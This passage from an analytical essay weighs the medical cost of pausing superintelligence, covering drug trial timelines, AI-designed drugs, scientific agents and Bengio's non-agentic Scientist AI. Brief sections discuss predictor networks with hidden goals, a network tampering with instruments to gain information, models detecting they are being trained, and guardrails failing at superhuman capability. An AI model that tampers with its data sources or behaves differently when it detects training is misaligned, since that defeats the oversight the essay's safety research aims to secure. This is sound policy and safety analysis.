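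Bostrom's moral distinction is reasonable, but it also supports his opponents' case. If allowing deaths is less bad than causing them, then deaths from disease during a pause should count for less than deaths from a failed launch. Supporters of the objection who use the distinction to excuse the gamble must also apply it when they count the deaths from delay.

### Delaying a cure and causing a death

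Even if more people would die under a pause, the pause may not wrong them. In one forum exchange, a critic of the objection argued that regulation which slows medicine fails to prevent harm rather than causing it. Patients can sue a factory whose chemicals gave them cancer, but not a scientist who retires a year before finding the cure.

A defender of faster AI replied that a government enforcing a pause is more like a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. The comparison is partly apt, because a pause would use the law to stop people who want to do the work. But the surgeon's operation endangers only the patient, whereas launching superintelligence would endanger everyone. Governments regularly use safety rules to ban activities that might help some people and kill others, and few would accuse them of murdering the people those activities might have saved.

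This answers the accusation that supporters of a pause would be killing the sick. But the deaths would still happen, and a government that could prevent some of them at little risk would have good reason to do so.

### Nobody has asked the patients

The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit complained that Bostrom's analysis in effect lets a social planner decide for the patient, and that it ignores common wishes such as wanting one's children to be happy or the world not to end. Bostrom answered that the analysis can inform a choice no matter who makes it, and that love for children and love for parents favor opposite choices.

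In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would reject even 1%. Ordinary risk aversion cannot explain that answer, because the degree of risk aversion Bostrom takes from health economics would lower the 97% limit on acceptable risk only to about 93%. People who refuse at 1% must doubt the promised benefit or care about something the model leaves out.

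People's interests also differ. Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, while the young and healthy have time to wait for better odds. A launch timed to suit an 80-year-old would therefore expose a child to a gamble the child doesn't yet need to take. Yudkowsky and Soares add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in danger for a possible cure.

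Nobody has asked patients whether they would accept a pause either, so the demand for consent applies to both sides. It applies more strongly to a launch, because people killed by a failed launch cannot reverse the decision the way voters can end a pause they regret.

### Other routes to the same cures

A pause that delays the most advanced AI might not delay every cure by the same amount. Yudkowsky and Soares point to gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI, all of which could continue without superintelligence. They also recommend preserving the brains of people who die in the meantime, so that later medicine might revive them. Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that today's preservation methods work, but notes that hardly anyone signs up.

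Bostrom accepts that better medicine would weaken the case for hurrying. He calculates that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. In his fuller model, when a system is five years away and the risk is 50%, cutting background mortality to 1/1,400 once the system is ready lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. The exemption is relevant to his argument because narrow or non-agentic AI might supply some of the better medicine.

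Forum critics complained that Bostrom models the progress of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such medical advances are without superintelligence. He does give a reason to doubt them, which is that new treatments must pass long clinical trials before they can lower death rates worldwide. But in his models, death rates fall on the day superintelligence launches. If its treatments also needed years of trials, an immediate launch would come too late for many people who are dying now.

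## What sets the speed of medical progress, and how much of it depends on AI?

Drug developers usually spend longer testing a drug on people than finding it in the laboratory. So far, AI has mainly sped up the laboratory work, so a pause of a few years would delay most new drugs by less than the length of the pause. The exceptions are drugs that nobody could discover without better AI, and people disagree about how many such drugs exist.

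### From target to pharmacy

Rentosertib is a good drug to follow because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the drug's target and to design the molecule. Insilico hopes the pill will treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills.

A target is usually a protein that helps to drive the disease. Insilico's software identified TNIK as a target, and a second set of programs generated molecules that might block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing a molecule for development. This usually takes 3 to 5 years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*. Insilico puts the direct cost at about $150,000, but *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises readers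 to treat that figure with caution. Such figures can leave a lot out. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that critics of an earlier AI-designed molecule complained that its much-quoted timeline ignored the time spent building the model.

Insilico then gave the drug to 78 healthy people in a phase 1 trial, which checks safety and dose. In the phase 2a trial, reported in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Patients could stay on their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. It rose by 98.4 mL in the group that took the highest daily dose all at once and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo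 group.

The difference of about 119 mL is larger than the roughly 80 mL that doctors consider meaningful for a patient. But each group had only about 18 people, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. Many drugs have had results this good at the same stage and then failed.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had dosed the first patient in its phase 3 trial of rentosertib. The trial will compare the drug with a placebo for 52 weeks in 320 people at 47 Chinese centres, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026). The main results are due in October 2029, and a lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if all goes well, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

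Fifteen months passed between the publication of the phase 2a results and the first phase 3 dose, almost as long as the whole discovery stage. Phase 3 will take about three years, although each patient takes the drug for only one year. Much of the remaining time is needed for 47 hospitals to find 320 suitable patients.

The table gives typical figures for other drugs. The trial figures come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as quoted by AIAIAI.FYI, and the estimate for the work before trials comes from *AI in Drug Discovery*.

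| Stage | Typical time | Share that move on | What better AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and molecule, then laboratory and animal tests | 3–6 years | Most projects never reach trials | Much of it, especially the search for a molecule |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, 20–100 people | Several months | About 70% | A little, through better choice of dose |
| Phase 2: first signs of benefit, up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | Recruitment; better targets would also mean fewer failures |
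| Phase 3: confirmation, 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | 25–30% | Recruitment, but not the time a disease takes to respond |
| Regulatory review | About 6 months for a priority drug | Varies | Preparing and checking documents |
| Delivery to patients | Often years | – | Very little |

Multiplying the three trial rates gives a drug entering phase 1 a 6–7% chance of getting through all three. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate of under 5%, with the three phases taking 10.8 years and costing $670.8 million, including failures and the cost of capital. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) gives figures of up to 15 years and $2.6 billion for the whole process.

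Even the longest times in the table add up to less than seven years for the three phases. In practice, clinical development took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Its author, Brian O'Dwyer, a president at IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies, reports that the time needed to enrol patients rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months. He also reports that companies spend longer between trials deciding whether to continue and preparing the next study. These gaps grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Reports and Publications*.

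Patients can still face a wait after a drug is approved. The IQVIA Institute also finds that nearly two-thirds of US prescriptions for newly launched drugs go unfilled in the first year, and that limited insurance coverage persists for several years. Faster drug discovery would not help a patient whose insurer refuses to pay.

### The record of AI-designed drugs

Regulators had not approved any AI-discovered drug by November 2026. The most widely cited count of trial results comes from Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group, who examined 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 compounds with phase 1 results succeeded (about 87%), but only 4 of the 10 with phase 2 results did.

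The usual phase 2 success rate is also around 40% in the comparisons these analysts use. Ten drugs are too few to show whether the true rate differs from that, because 4 successes out of 10 are statistically compatible with anything from about 12% to 74%. The phase 1 advantage looks large compared with a historical rate of 40–65%, but much smaller compared with the FDA's 70%.

A newer analysis avoids part of this problem by comparing drugs from companies of similar size. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that small companies' AI-enabled drugs passed phase 1 trials 75% of the time over the latest three years, well above the rate for other drugs from small companies. In phase 2 the two groups did about equally well. The sample was again small, and success rates across the industry had not changed from the previous year.

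If AI raises the phase 1 success rate from 50% to 75% and leaves phase 2 at 40%, 30 of every 100 drugs entering trials reach phase 3, up from 20. That gain is worthwhile, but patients benefit only if the extra drugs also pass phase 3. According to ProMarket, Boston Consulting Group judged the net effect positive but modest.

One explanation for the pattern is that AI has mostly helped chemists make better molecules for known targets. A well-made molecule can do better in phase 1 because it is less likely to be toxic or break down too quickly. Phase 2 tests whether blocking the target treats the disease, so even a perfect molecule will fail if it targets the wrong protein. Andreas Bender and colleagues add that most AI programmes involved well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems were less likely anyway, so some of the phase 1 advantage reflects the choice of project.

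Several AI-associated drugs have failed. Recursion reported limited efficacy for REC-994, and Verge Genomics' candidate for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get past an early trial. Schrödinger stopped testing SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths, according to IntuitionLabs.

The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda bought for $4 billion. RTTNews' *Takeda's Phase 3 Study of Oral Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis* reports that in two successful phase 3 trials, one of which enrolled 1,108 people, 69–71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on placebo. Zasocitinib also beat Sotyktu, a rival pill that works on the same protein, in a direct comparison (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). The FDA should decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027,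 according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is disputed. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a known target. Nimbus's head of research has rejected the label "first AI-approved drug" for the compound, which the company identified in 2020. The tools of 2020 were far weaker than today's general models, so the drug is evidence for specialised software, not for frontier AI. Even though zasocitinib passed its trials and received priority review, it will have taken about seven years to get from identification to the expected decision.

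Rentosertib's phase 3 trial is the more informative test, because researchers used AI to choose the target as well as the molecule. If the trial succeeds, AI will have helped with the part of drug development where most candidates fail.

### Can more intelligence shorten the trials?

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is the best-known case for rapid progress. He predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 (quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024). That period begins when "powerful AI" arrives, by which he means systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. According to McCarty's summary in *Levers for Biological Progress*, Amodei expects the benefits to include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

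Amodei argues that a small number of researchers make most of the great discoveries in biology, and often the same people make several. This suggests that skill matters more than luck, so a large supply of skilled AI researchers should produce many more discoveries. He does not assume that thinking can replace experiments, and Shimabukuro (2026) points out that his essay allows for slow animal studies, hardware design and clinical trials. Amodei is very sceptical that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year.

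Slow trials still make Amodei's timetable hard to meet. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the regulatory pipeline typically takes 7 to 8 years. At that speed, a drug approved within a decade of powerful AI's arrival would have to leave the laboratory in the first two or three years. Most of the discoveries in his "compressed century" would still be in trials when the decade ended.

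Amodei proposes shortening the trials as well. He suggests that AI could predict toxicity and so replace some animal tests, choose doses more accurately, and supply "synthetic control arms", which use existing data in place of some patients on placebo. He also wants regulators to prepare for surrogate endpoints, early measurements that stand in for a slow outcome such as survival. He expects that without such reforms, AI will produce more drug candidates than the system can handle.

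Better drugs would also need smaller trials. For a given level of statistical confidence, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the drug's effect:

patients needed ∝ (variation between patients / size of effect)²

Doubling the effect therefore cuts the number of patients needed to a quarter. A trial that needed 320 people would need only 80, and hospitals could enrol them much faster. But if the trial measures a year of lung decline, each patient still has to take the drug for a year. Regulators may also want more patients than the formula gives, since a trial of 80 people would probably miss a side effect that harms one in a thousand.

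Sceptics think a lack of data holds biology back more than a lack of intelligence. Companies could train chatbots on billions of examples of human writing, but nobody has a comparable record of what happens inside human bodies, and privacy laws make one hard to collect. Feedback is also slower than for chatbots, whose answers a person can rate in seconds, because a drug's long-term harms may take decades to appear.

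Defenders of fast progress reply that a superintelligence could run vast numbers of small experiments on human tissue, use animals that develop disease within weeks, or simulate the body in a computer. The tissue and animal experiments would help researchers choose which drugs to test. Simulation is much more speculative, because biology has no compact set of laws from which to calculate how a change in one molecule will affect a whole person ten years later. A regulator would have little reason to trust such a simulation until it had correctly predicted the results of many real trials.

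The evidence so far favours the sceptics on timing. AI use in drug research has spread, but clinical development has become no faster. O'Dwyer believes that running trials well is now a bigger constraint than scientific capability. His company sells help with running trials, but the enrolment figures support him. Those figures cannot refute Amodei's forecast, because it concerns systems more capable than those behind the drugs now in trials. We do not yet know whether such systems could find treatments that work so well that trials become short and easy.

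### What a three-year pause does to one drug

Suppose discovery takes four years without advanced AI, and trials and approval take seven. A new AI system would halve the discovery stage but leave the trials unchanged. The system is available today if there is no pause, or in three years if there is a three-year pause.

Without a pause, a team that starts today finishes discovery in two years and wins approval after nine years. Under the pause, the team works at the old speed for three years and completes three-quarters of the discovery work. The new AI then does the remaining quarter in six months instead of a year. Discovery ends after 3.5 years, and approval comes after 10.5 years. The three-year pause delays the drug by 18 months.

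If *P* is the length of the pause, *D* is the normal length of discovery and *s* is the number of times faster AI makes it, then:

delay = (the smaller of P and D) × (1 − 1/s)

Other assumptions give different delays:

| Case | Approval without a pause | Approval with a pause | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI halves discovery | Year 9 | Year 10.5 | 1.5 years |
| AI makes discovery ten times faster | Year 7.4 | Year 10.1 | 2.7 years |
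| Only the new AI can discover the drug, in two years | Year 9 | Year 12 | 3 years |
| The drug is entering trials as the pause begins | Year 7 | Year 7 | None |
| The same drug, if AI would also cut trials from seven years to five | Year 5 | Year 5.9 | About 10 months |

In the first case, a pause would cause no delay if the AI that halves discovery time already existed and people could keep using it, as MIRI's draft treaty would allow. The pause would postpone only further improvements. Insilico's 18-month discovery stage suggests that some such tools already exist.

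If AI speeds up only discovery, a pause starting today would change no approval dates for the first seven years, because every drug approved in that period has already left the laboratory. Bostrom's and Barnett's largest figures treat every death during a pause as preventable, which would be correct only if AI drastically shortened trials or helped patients in some other way.

A pause could also leave companies choosing drug targets with worse tools, a harm that approval dates don't capture. If better AI target selection raised the phase 2 success rate from 40% to 60%, 180 of every 300 drugs tested would pass instead of 120. Companies that picked 300 targets with the old tools during a pause would have 60 fewer successes, and the patients those drugs would have helped would have to wait for someone to start again.

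## Can AI that does not act as an agent do the scientific work?

Biologists and doctors have already achieved a great deal with narrow scientific models, which have no goals and take no actions. Scientific agents have started to take over the reading, planning and data analysis around these models, but people still ran the experiments behind most of the agents' biomedical results. So a capable non-agentic system with human operators could probably have produced many of the same results, though more slowly. Nobody has tested this, partly because no general non-agentic system exists.

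### Narrow scientific models

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence and gives a confidence score for each part. Google DeepMind and its partners have released more than 200 million predicted structures, and two of the model's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A biologist still picks the protein and decides what to do with the prediction.

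Other models propose new proteins for a given purpose. In *De novo designed proteins neutralize lethal snake venom toxins*, Vázquez Torres and colleagues (2025) used the model RFdiffusion to design small proteins that bind to toxins in cobra venom. The best designs protected mice from an otherwise lethal dose of toxin. The researchers chose the toxins, decided which designs to make and ran the tests.

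Genome models do similar work with DNA. In the Arc Institute's tests on BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, Evo 2 distinguished harmful mutations from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy. King and colleagues (2025) used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria (*Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*). They built about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of these overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus. Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics cannot, but the same ability could help someone design a harmful virus.

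The best evidence from patients comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Software scored each scan for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with the software and 73.8% when two radiologists worked without it, and the software did not increase false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with the software, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the trial has not shown that fewer women die.

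In all these cases people chose the question, but predictive software can help with that choice too. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) reports that Insilico's software found TNIK, the target of rentosertib, by searching text and other data and calculating each candidate's probability of success. Choosing a target can therefore be a prediction task. The paper lists this software under the same research step as a team of AI agents that turns a broad problem into a specific question.

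### Scientific agents

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of agents built on the company's Gemini model. A scientist gives it a research goal, and the agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and compare them in a tournament. They then revise the winners and enter them again. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) reports that the hypotheses kept improving, as judged by automated scoring, when the system used more computing time. Laboratory tests are more persuasive. Some of the existing drugs that Co-Scientist suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia worked against leukaemia cells. These results are preliminary, because many compounds that kill cancer cells in a dish later fail in patients. The system also proposed an explanation for how some antibiotic resistance spreads, which researchers at Imperial College London had already discovered but not yet published.

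Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, covered more of the research cycle. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked the system to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature, proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and listed drugs to try. People ran the tests, Robin analysed the results, and a second round led to ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. The project took about two and a half months. The evidence comes from tests on cells, so only a trial can show whether ripasudil helps patients.

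FutureHouse's spin-off, Edison Scientific, built Kosmos, which starts with a dataset and a research objective and works for up to 12 hours. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Scientists who worked with it estimated that a long run did about six months of their own work. Independent reviewers judged 79% of the statements in its reports accurate. Accuracy was about 86% for data analysis but only 58% for statements that interpreted the evidence as a whole. A system that could not run code would still be useful here if it gave a reliable probability for each interpretation.

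Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that it correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%. These results are among the strongest in medicine in 2026, although real patients are harder to question than written cases.

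Robots can replace the people who run experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. Over six rounds, the model designed more than 36,000 chemical mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. The best mixture cut the cost of the protein by 40%.

| System | What the agent did | What people did | Could people have replaced the agent's actions? |
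|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | Proposed, criticised and ranked hypotheses | Set the goal, chose ideas and tested them | Yes, by asking a non-agentic system for hypotheses and their probabilities |
| Robin | Searched papers, suggested drugs, analysed results, planned the next round | Ran the cell tests | Yes, with some delay in each round |
| Kosmos | Read papers, wrote and ran code, chose what to analyse next | Supplied the data and objective, checked the conclusions | Only in part, because approving every step would take too long |
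| MAI-DxO | Asked questions, ordered tests, made a diagnosis | Prepared the cases | Yes, a doctor could order each recommended test |
| GPT-5 with Ginkgo's robots | Designed each round of mixtures from the last results | Handled reagents and oversaw the machines | Partly: people could approve six rounds, but not mix 36,000 samples by hand |

Agency made the most difference in Kosmos, where each analysis is quick and determines the next. In the other four systems, either the actions were few enough for a person to take or approve, or a conventional laboratory robot could carry them out from a fixed list. But all five run on general language models, which the exemption would not cover even if a person approved every action. A non-agentic replacement would need to contain as much knowledge as those models.

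*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but that the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". In mathematics, a computer can often check a candidate solution with very little computation, so a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the best. A biological test is slow and expensive and may give only a partial answer. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats checking the coming increase in AI-generated ideas as the most urgent problem for science funders. If laboratories already have more good ideas than they can test, an agent that produces ideas faster will add little, and predicting which ideas are worth testing becomes more valuable.

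### How a Scientist AI would choose experiments

Bengio and colleagues describe a research cycle in which the AI proposes experiments and people carry them out:

1. Scientist AI uses the existing data to generate competing theories and gives each one a probability.
2. It proposes experiments and ranks them by how much they should reduce uncertainty about the theories.
3. A second copy of the system screens out dangerous or unethical experiments.
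4. Scientists choose experiments from the list and run them.
5. The results join the data, and the cycle starts again.

The ranking uses a standard measure from information theory. The uncertainty about a set of theories with probabilities *p* is

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Two equally likely theories have an uncertainty of 1 bit, and a theory that is certainly true leaves 0 bits. The expected information from an experiment is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty once the result is known:

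expected information = H(now) − Σ P(result) × H(after that result)

Suppose theory A holds that overactive scar-forming cells drive a lung disease, and theory B blames the immune system. Each has a probability of 50%. Three experiments on a drug that blocks the scar-forming cells might compare as follows:

| Experiment | Chance of a positive result under A | Under B | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
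| Test on lung cells | 80% | 20% | 0.28 bits |
| Mouse study | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Repeat of an earlier safety test | 95% | 95% | 0 bits |

The safety test will almost certainly succeed, but it can't help choose between the theories. A positive mouse study would raise the probability of theory A from 50% to 90%. The cell test would then be expected to provide only 0.10 bits of information, so the system has to rank the tests again after each result.

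The scientists still have to weigh the cost of each experiment. If the mouse study costs ten times as much as the cell test, the cell test gives more information for the money. People also have to decide which diseases and theories matter, because the score gives a bit of knowledge about a rare, harmless condition the same value as a bit about lung cancer.

A laboratory could run far more experiments than any system could list, so Bengio and colleagues would train a separate network to suggest informative ones more often. To create its training data, the system would pick an experiment, pick a theory in proportion to its probability, and simulate the result as if that theory were true. A second network would learn from many such examples to estimate how much information an experiment would provide, so the system would not have to calculate this in full each time.

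Goals could also return here. A network that searches for ways to gain information might suggest tampering with the source, for example by making an instrument give more predictable readings. Bengio and colleagues would bar the network from proposing such tampering and have the system reason about a world that its own computations do not affect.

For the last step in the cycle, retraining a large model after every experiment would be expensive, so a laboratory would prefer to type each result into the next query. But if a script supplies the results automatically, the same feedback can turn Scientist AI into an agent. A workable exemption would have to let scientists enter results by hand.

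### What LawZero had shown by late 2026

LawZero's main result in 2026 was a mathematical argument that its training method is unlikely to produce a system with hidden goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even behind a guardrail, would raise the risk of some specified harm above a chosen limit. They then prove that

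chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous networks at any level of accuracy among randomly initialised networks. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that the trained network is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

The strength of the result depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 important messages to each of them. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But errors in neural networks are often related, and a single tendency to underestimate slow psychological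 harm could cause all 10,000. Bengio and colleagues say that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence, but that leaves R unknown.

They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could disprove a claimed value of R by finding many dangerous predictors at the same level of accuracy, but a failed search would not prove safety.

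The safety case also does not cover misuse, mistakes caused by too little data, or agents built on top of the predictor. The paper's claims about accuracy apply in the limit of enough data and computing power. The paper specifies what converting training text into attributed claims must achieve but does not provide a finished method. Even if every assumption holds, the argument does not show how good the system would be at finding drugs.

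LawZero's experiments had not filled that gap, and LawZero had not published a scientific discovery by a Scientist AI. One paper on its research page tests whether ordinary language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families can detect changes that researchers make to their internal activity. This is relevant to whether a model can tell it is being trained.

LawZero was still small in July, with a staff of about 40 who had not decided what their product would be, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). Later that month, Nvidia donated computing resources to help train and evaluate the main parts of Scientist AI at scale (LawZero, 2026). According to Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

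Medical research was still secondary to the guardrail. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) mentions help with medical hypotheses only as an additional use. In a 2026 conference talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio again gave monitoring other AI systems as his example.

### The case that science needs agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will always be tempted to replace systems that only advise with systems that act. One reason is speed. As software makes the other steps faster, the person who approves each step takes up more of the total time. The gain from removing that person depends on how long the other steps take:

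| Task | Time for the task itself | Time for human approval | Gain from removing the approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell experiment | 14 days | 1 day | 7% faster |
| Computer analysis | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 11 times faster |

Branwen's point is therefore strong for data analysis and weak for most laboratory work and clinical trials. It will get stronger as robots make experiments faster.

Branwen also argues that agents learn better because they can choose which data to study and which experiment to run next. Adaptive experiments can reach the same conclusion with far fewer observations than experiments that follow a fixed plan. He adds that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always behave like an advisory tool by declining to act.

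The logical argument does not show that the gap is large, and Branwen notes that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. Many of the choices he lists happen inside the computation. For example, attention lets a network give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input. AlphaFold uses attention, and nobody would call it an agent for that reason. Choosing the next experiment is different because it affects the world, but a Scientist AI could rank the options and leave the choice to a person. Research would still adapt to each result, but only as fast as that person could make decisions.

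*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on LessWrong, makes the related objection that a system may be unable to understand the world without acting, because observation alone often cannot separate cause from correlation. For example, people who take a vitamin may be healthier because they are richer. But people can run the experiments instead of the AI. When doctors randomly assign patients to take a vitamin or a placebo, a model can learn about cause and effect from the results. A Scientist AI would need data from many such experiments, and it could request more.

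Keeping a person in charge may not always help. Branwen describes chess tournaments in which people played with computer assistance. The human partner was valuable at first, but by around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. A biologist who approves every suggestion without understanding it would delay research and add little safety. For now, biologists have more to add than those chess players did, because they know things about their cells, equipment and patients that no dataset records.

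Matthew Barnett, the critic of a pause, expects AlphaFold to matter much less to human health than general digital agents that can do many different jobs. Medicine needs factories, supply chains and trained staff as well as discoveries. He argues that spending more on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners depended on other industries, including large-scale production of liquid helium. He thinks the same abilities make general agents both useful and dangerous.

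Barnett is right that discovery is only part of the work. Agents could recruit trial patients, prepare regulatory documents and manage factories, none of which a protein model can do. But his example suggests a limit on what agents could achieve quickly, since somebody would still have to build the helium plants. Narrow software can also do some administrative tasks, such as matching patients' records to trials. A pause that exempted only non-agentic AI would forgo much more in the other industries Barnett describes than in drug discovery.

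### Bengio's answer

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that research consists of gaining knowledge through experiments and analysis, neither of which requires an AI with its own goals. Most projects concern one field, so narrow models might be enough "for now" or could at least assist people. For problems that need wider knowledge, they suggest using a general Scientist AI to train narrow models that have some of its abilities but know only one field. This would suit an exemption well because many more laboratories could safely use the narrow models than the general one, although somebody would still have to build the general one first.

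Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, reports that Bengio has since extended the design and now believes the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. If Bengio is right, the dispute over whether science needs agency matters less to LawZero. It matters just as much to the exemption, though, because the exemption would not cover such an agent. The published safety case does not cover such an agent either.

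Wiblin reports that critics doubt the design would work so well in practice and worry that it will arrive too late, because leading models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. A pause would give LawZero time to catch up, but it would not help if the design itself fails. A commenter on the paper by Bengio and colleagues thinks that its safeguards reduce agency, but that basically all of them would break down once a system had superhuman abilities.

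### A comparison that could settle it

The MAI-DxO results compare an AI working alone with doctors working alone. To find out how much agency contributes, researchers would also need to test doctors or scientists who receive advice from a system that takes no actions.

A useful experiment would give the same set of research problems to three groups, with equal time and laboratory budgets:

- an agent that plans the work, runs the analyses and orders experiments from a robotic laboratory;
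- scientists who can question the same underlying model but must choose and run every step themselves;
- scientists with only narrow scientific models and ordinary software.

An independent laboratory would try to reproduce each finding without knowing which group produced it. The researchers would then count confirmed findings per month and per dollar. The problems should include some that need only data analysis and others that need slow experiments, because agency probably helps much more with the first kind. The study would need about 200 problems per group to reliably detect a difference if agents solved 20% of them and the scientists advised by the model solved 10%. Tests on cells would be affordable at that scale, but clinical trials would not.

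Laboratories could run this experiment with today's language models. It would measure the value of letting a model act, but not what is lost by training a model to have no goals. To measure that loss, the scientists advised by the model would have to repeat the work with a Scientist AI trained on similar data with similar computing power.

If scientists advised by a non-agentic AI confirmed nearly as many findings as the agent on problems that need slow experiments, Bengio's 2025 argument would hold for most of drug discovery. If they confirmed far fewer even on those problems, Branwen and Barnett would be right, and an exemption that excludes agents would give up much of what AI could do for medicine.

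## How much of the medical cost of a pause would the exemption recover?

The retained share is the fraction of AI's medical benefit that would still arrive during a pause because of the exemption. It depends only partly on whether scientists need agents.

retained share = (benefit under a pause with the exemption − benefit under the pause alone) / (benefit with no pause − benefit under the pause alone)

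Suppose AI would save 50 million lives over ten years without a pause. Under a pause with no exemption, it would save 10 million, because doctors could keep using the tools they have. If the exemption raised that to 24 million, it would recover 14 million of the 40 million lives otherwise lost, a retained share of 35%. Subtracting the 10 million from both totals avoids crediting the exemption with lives saved by small models that MIRI's treaty, for example, would have allowed anyway.

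Nobody has measured the retained share. It is roughly the product of three factors:

retained share ≈ A × B × C

- **A** is the fraction of the threatened benefit that comes from classes of AI the exemption keeps legal.
- **B** is the money and talent those classes would have, relative to a world without a pause. It can exceed 1.
- **C** is the fraction of their usefulness that survives without new advances from the paused general models.

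### What stays legal

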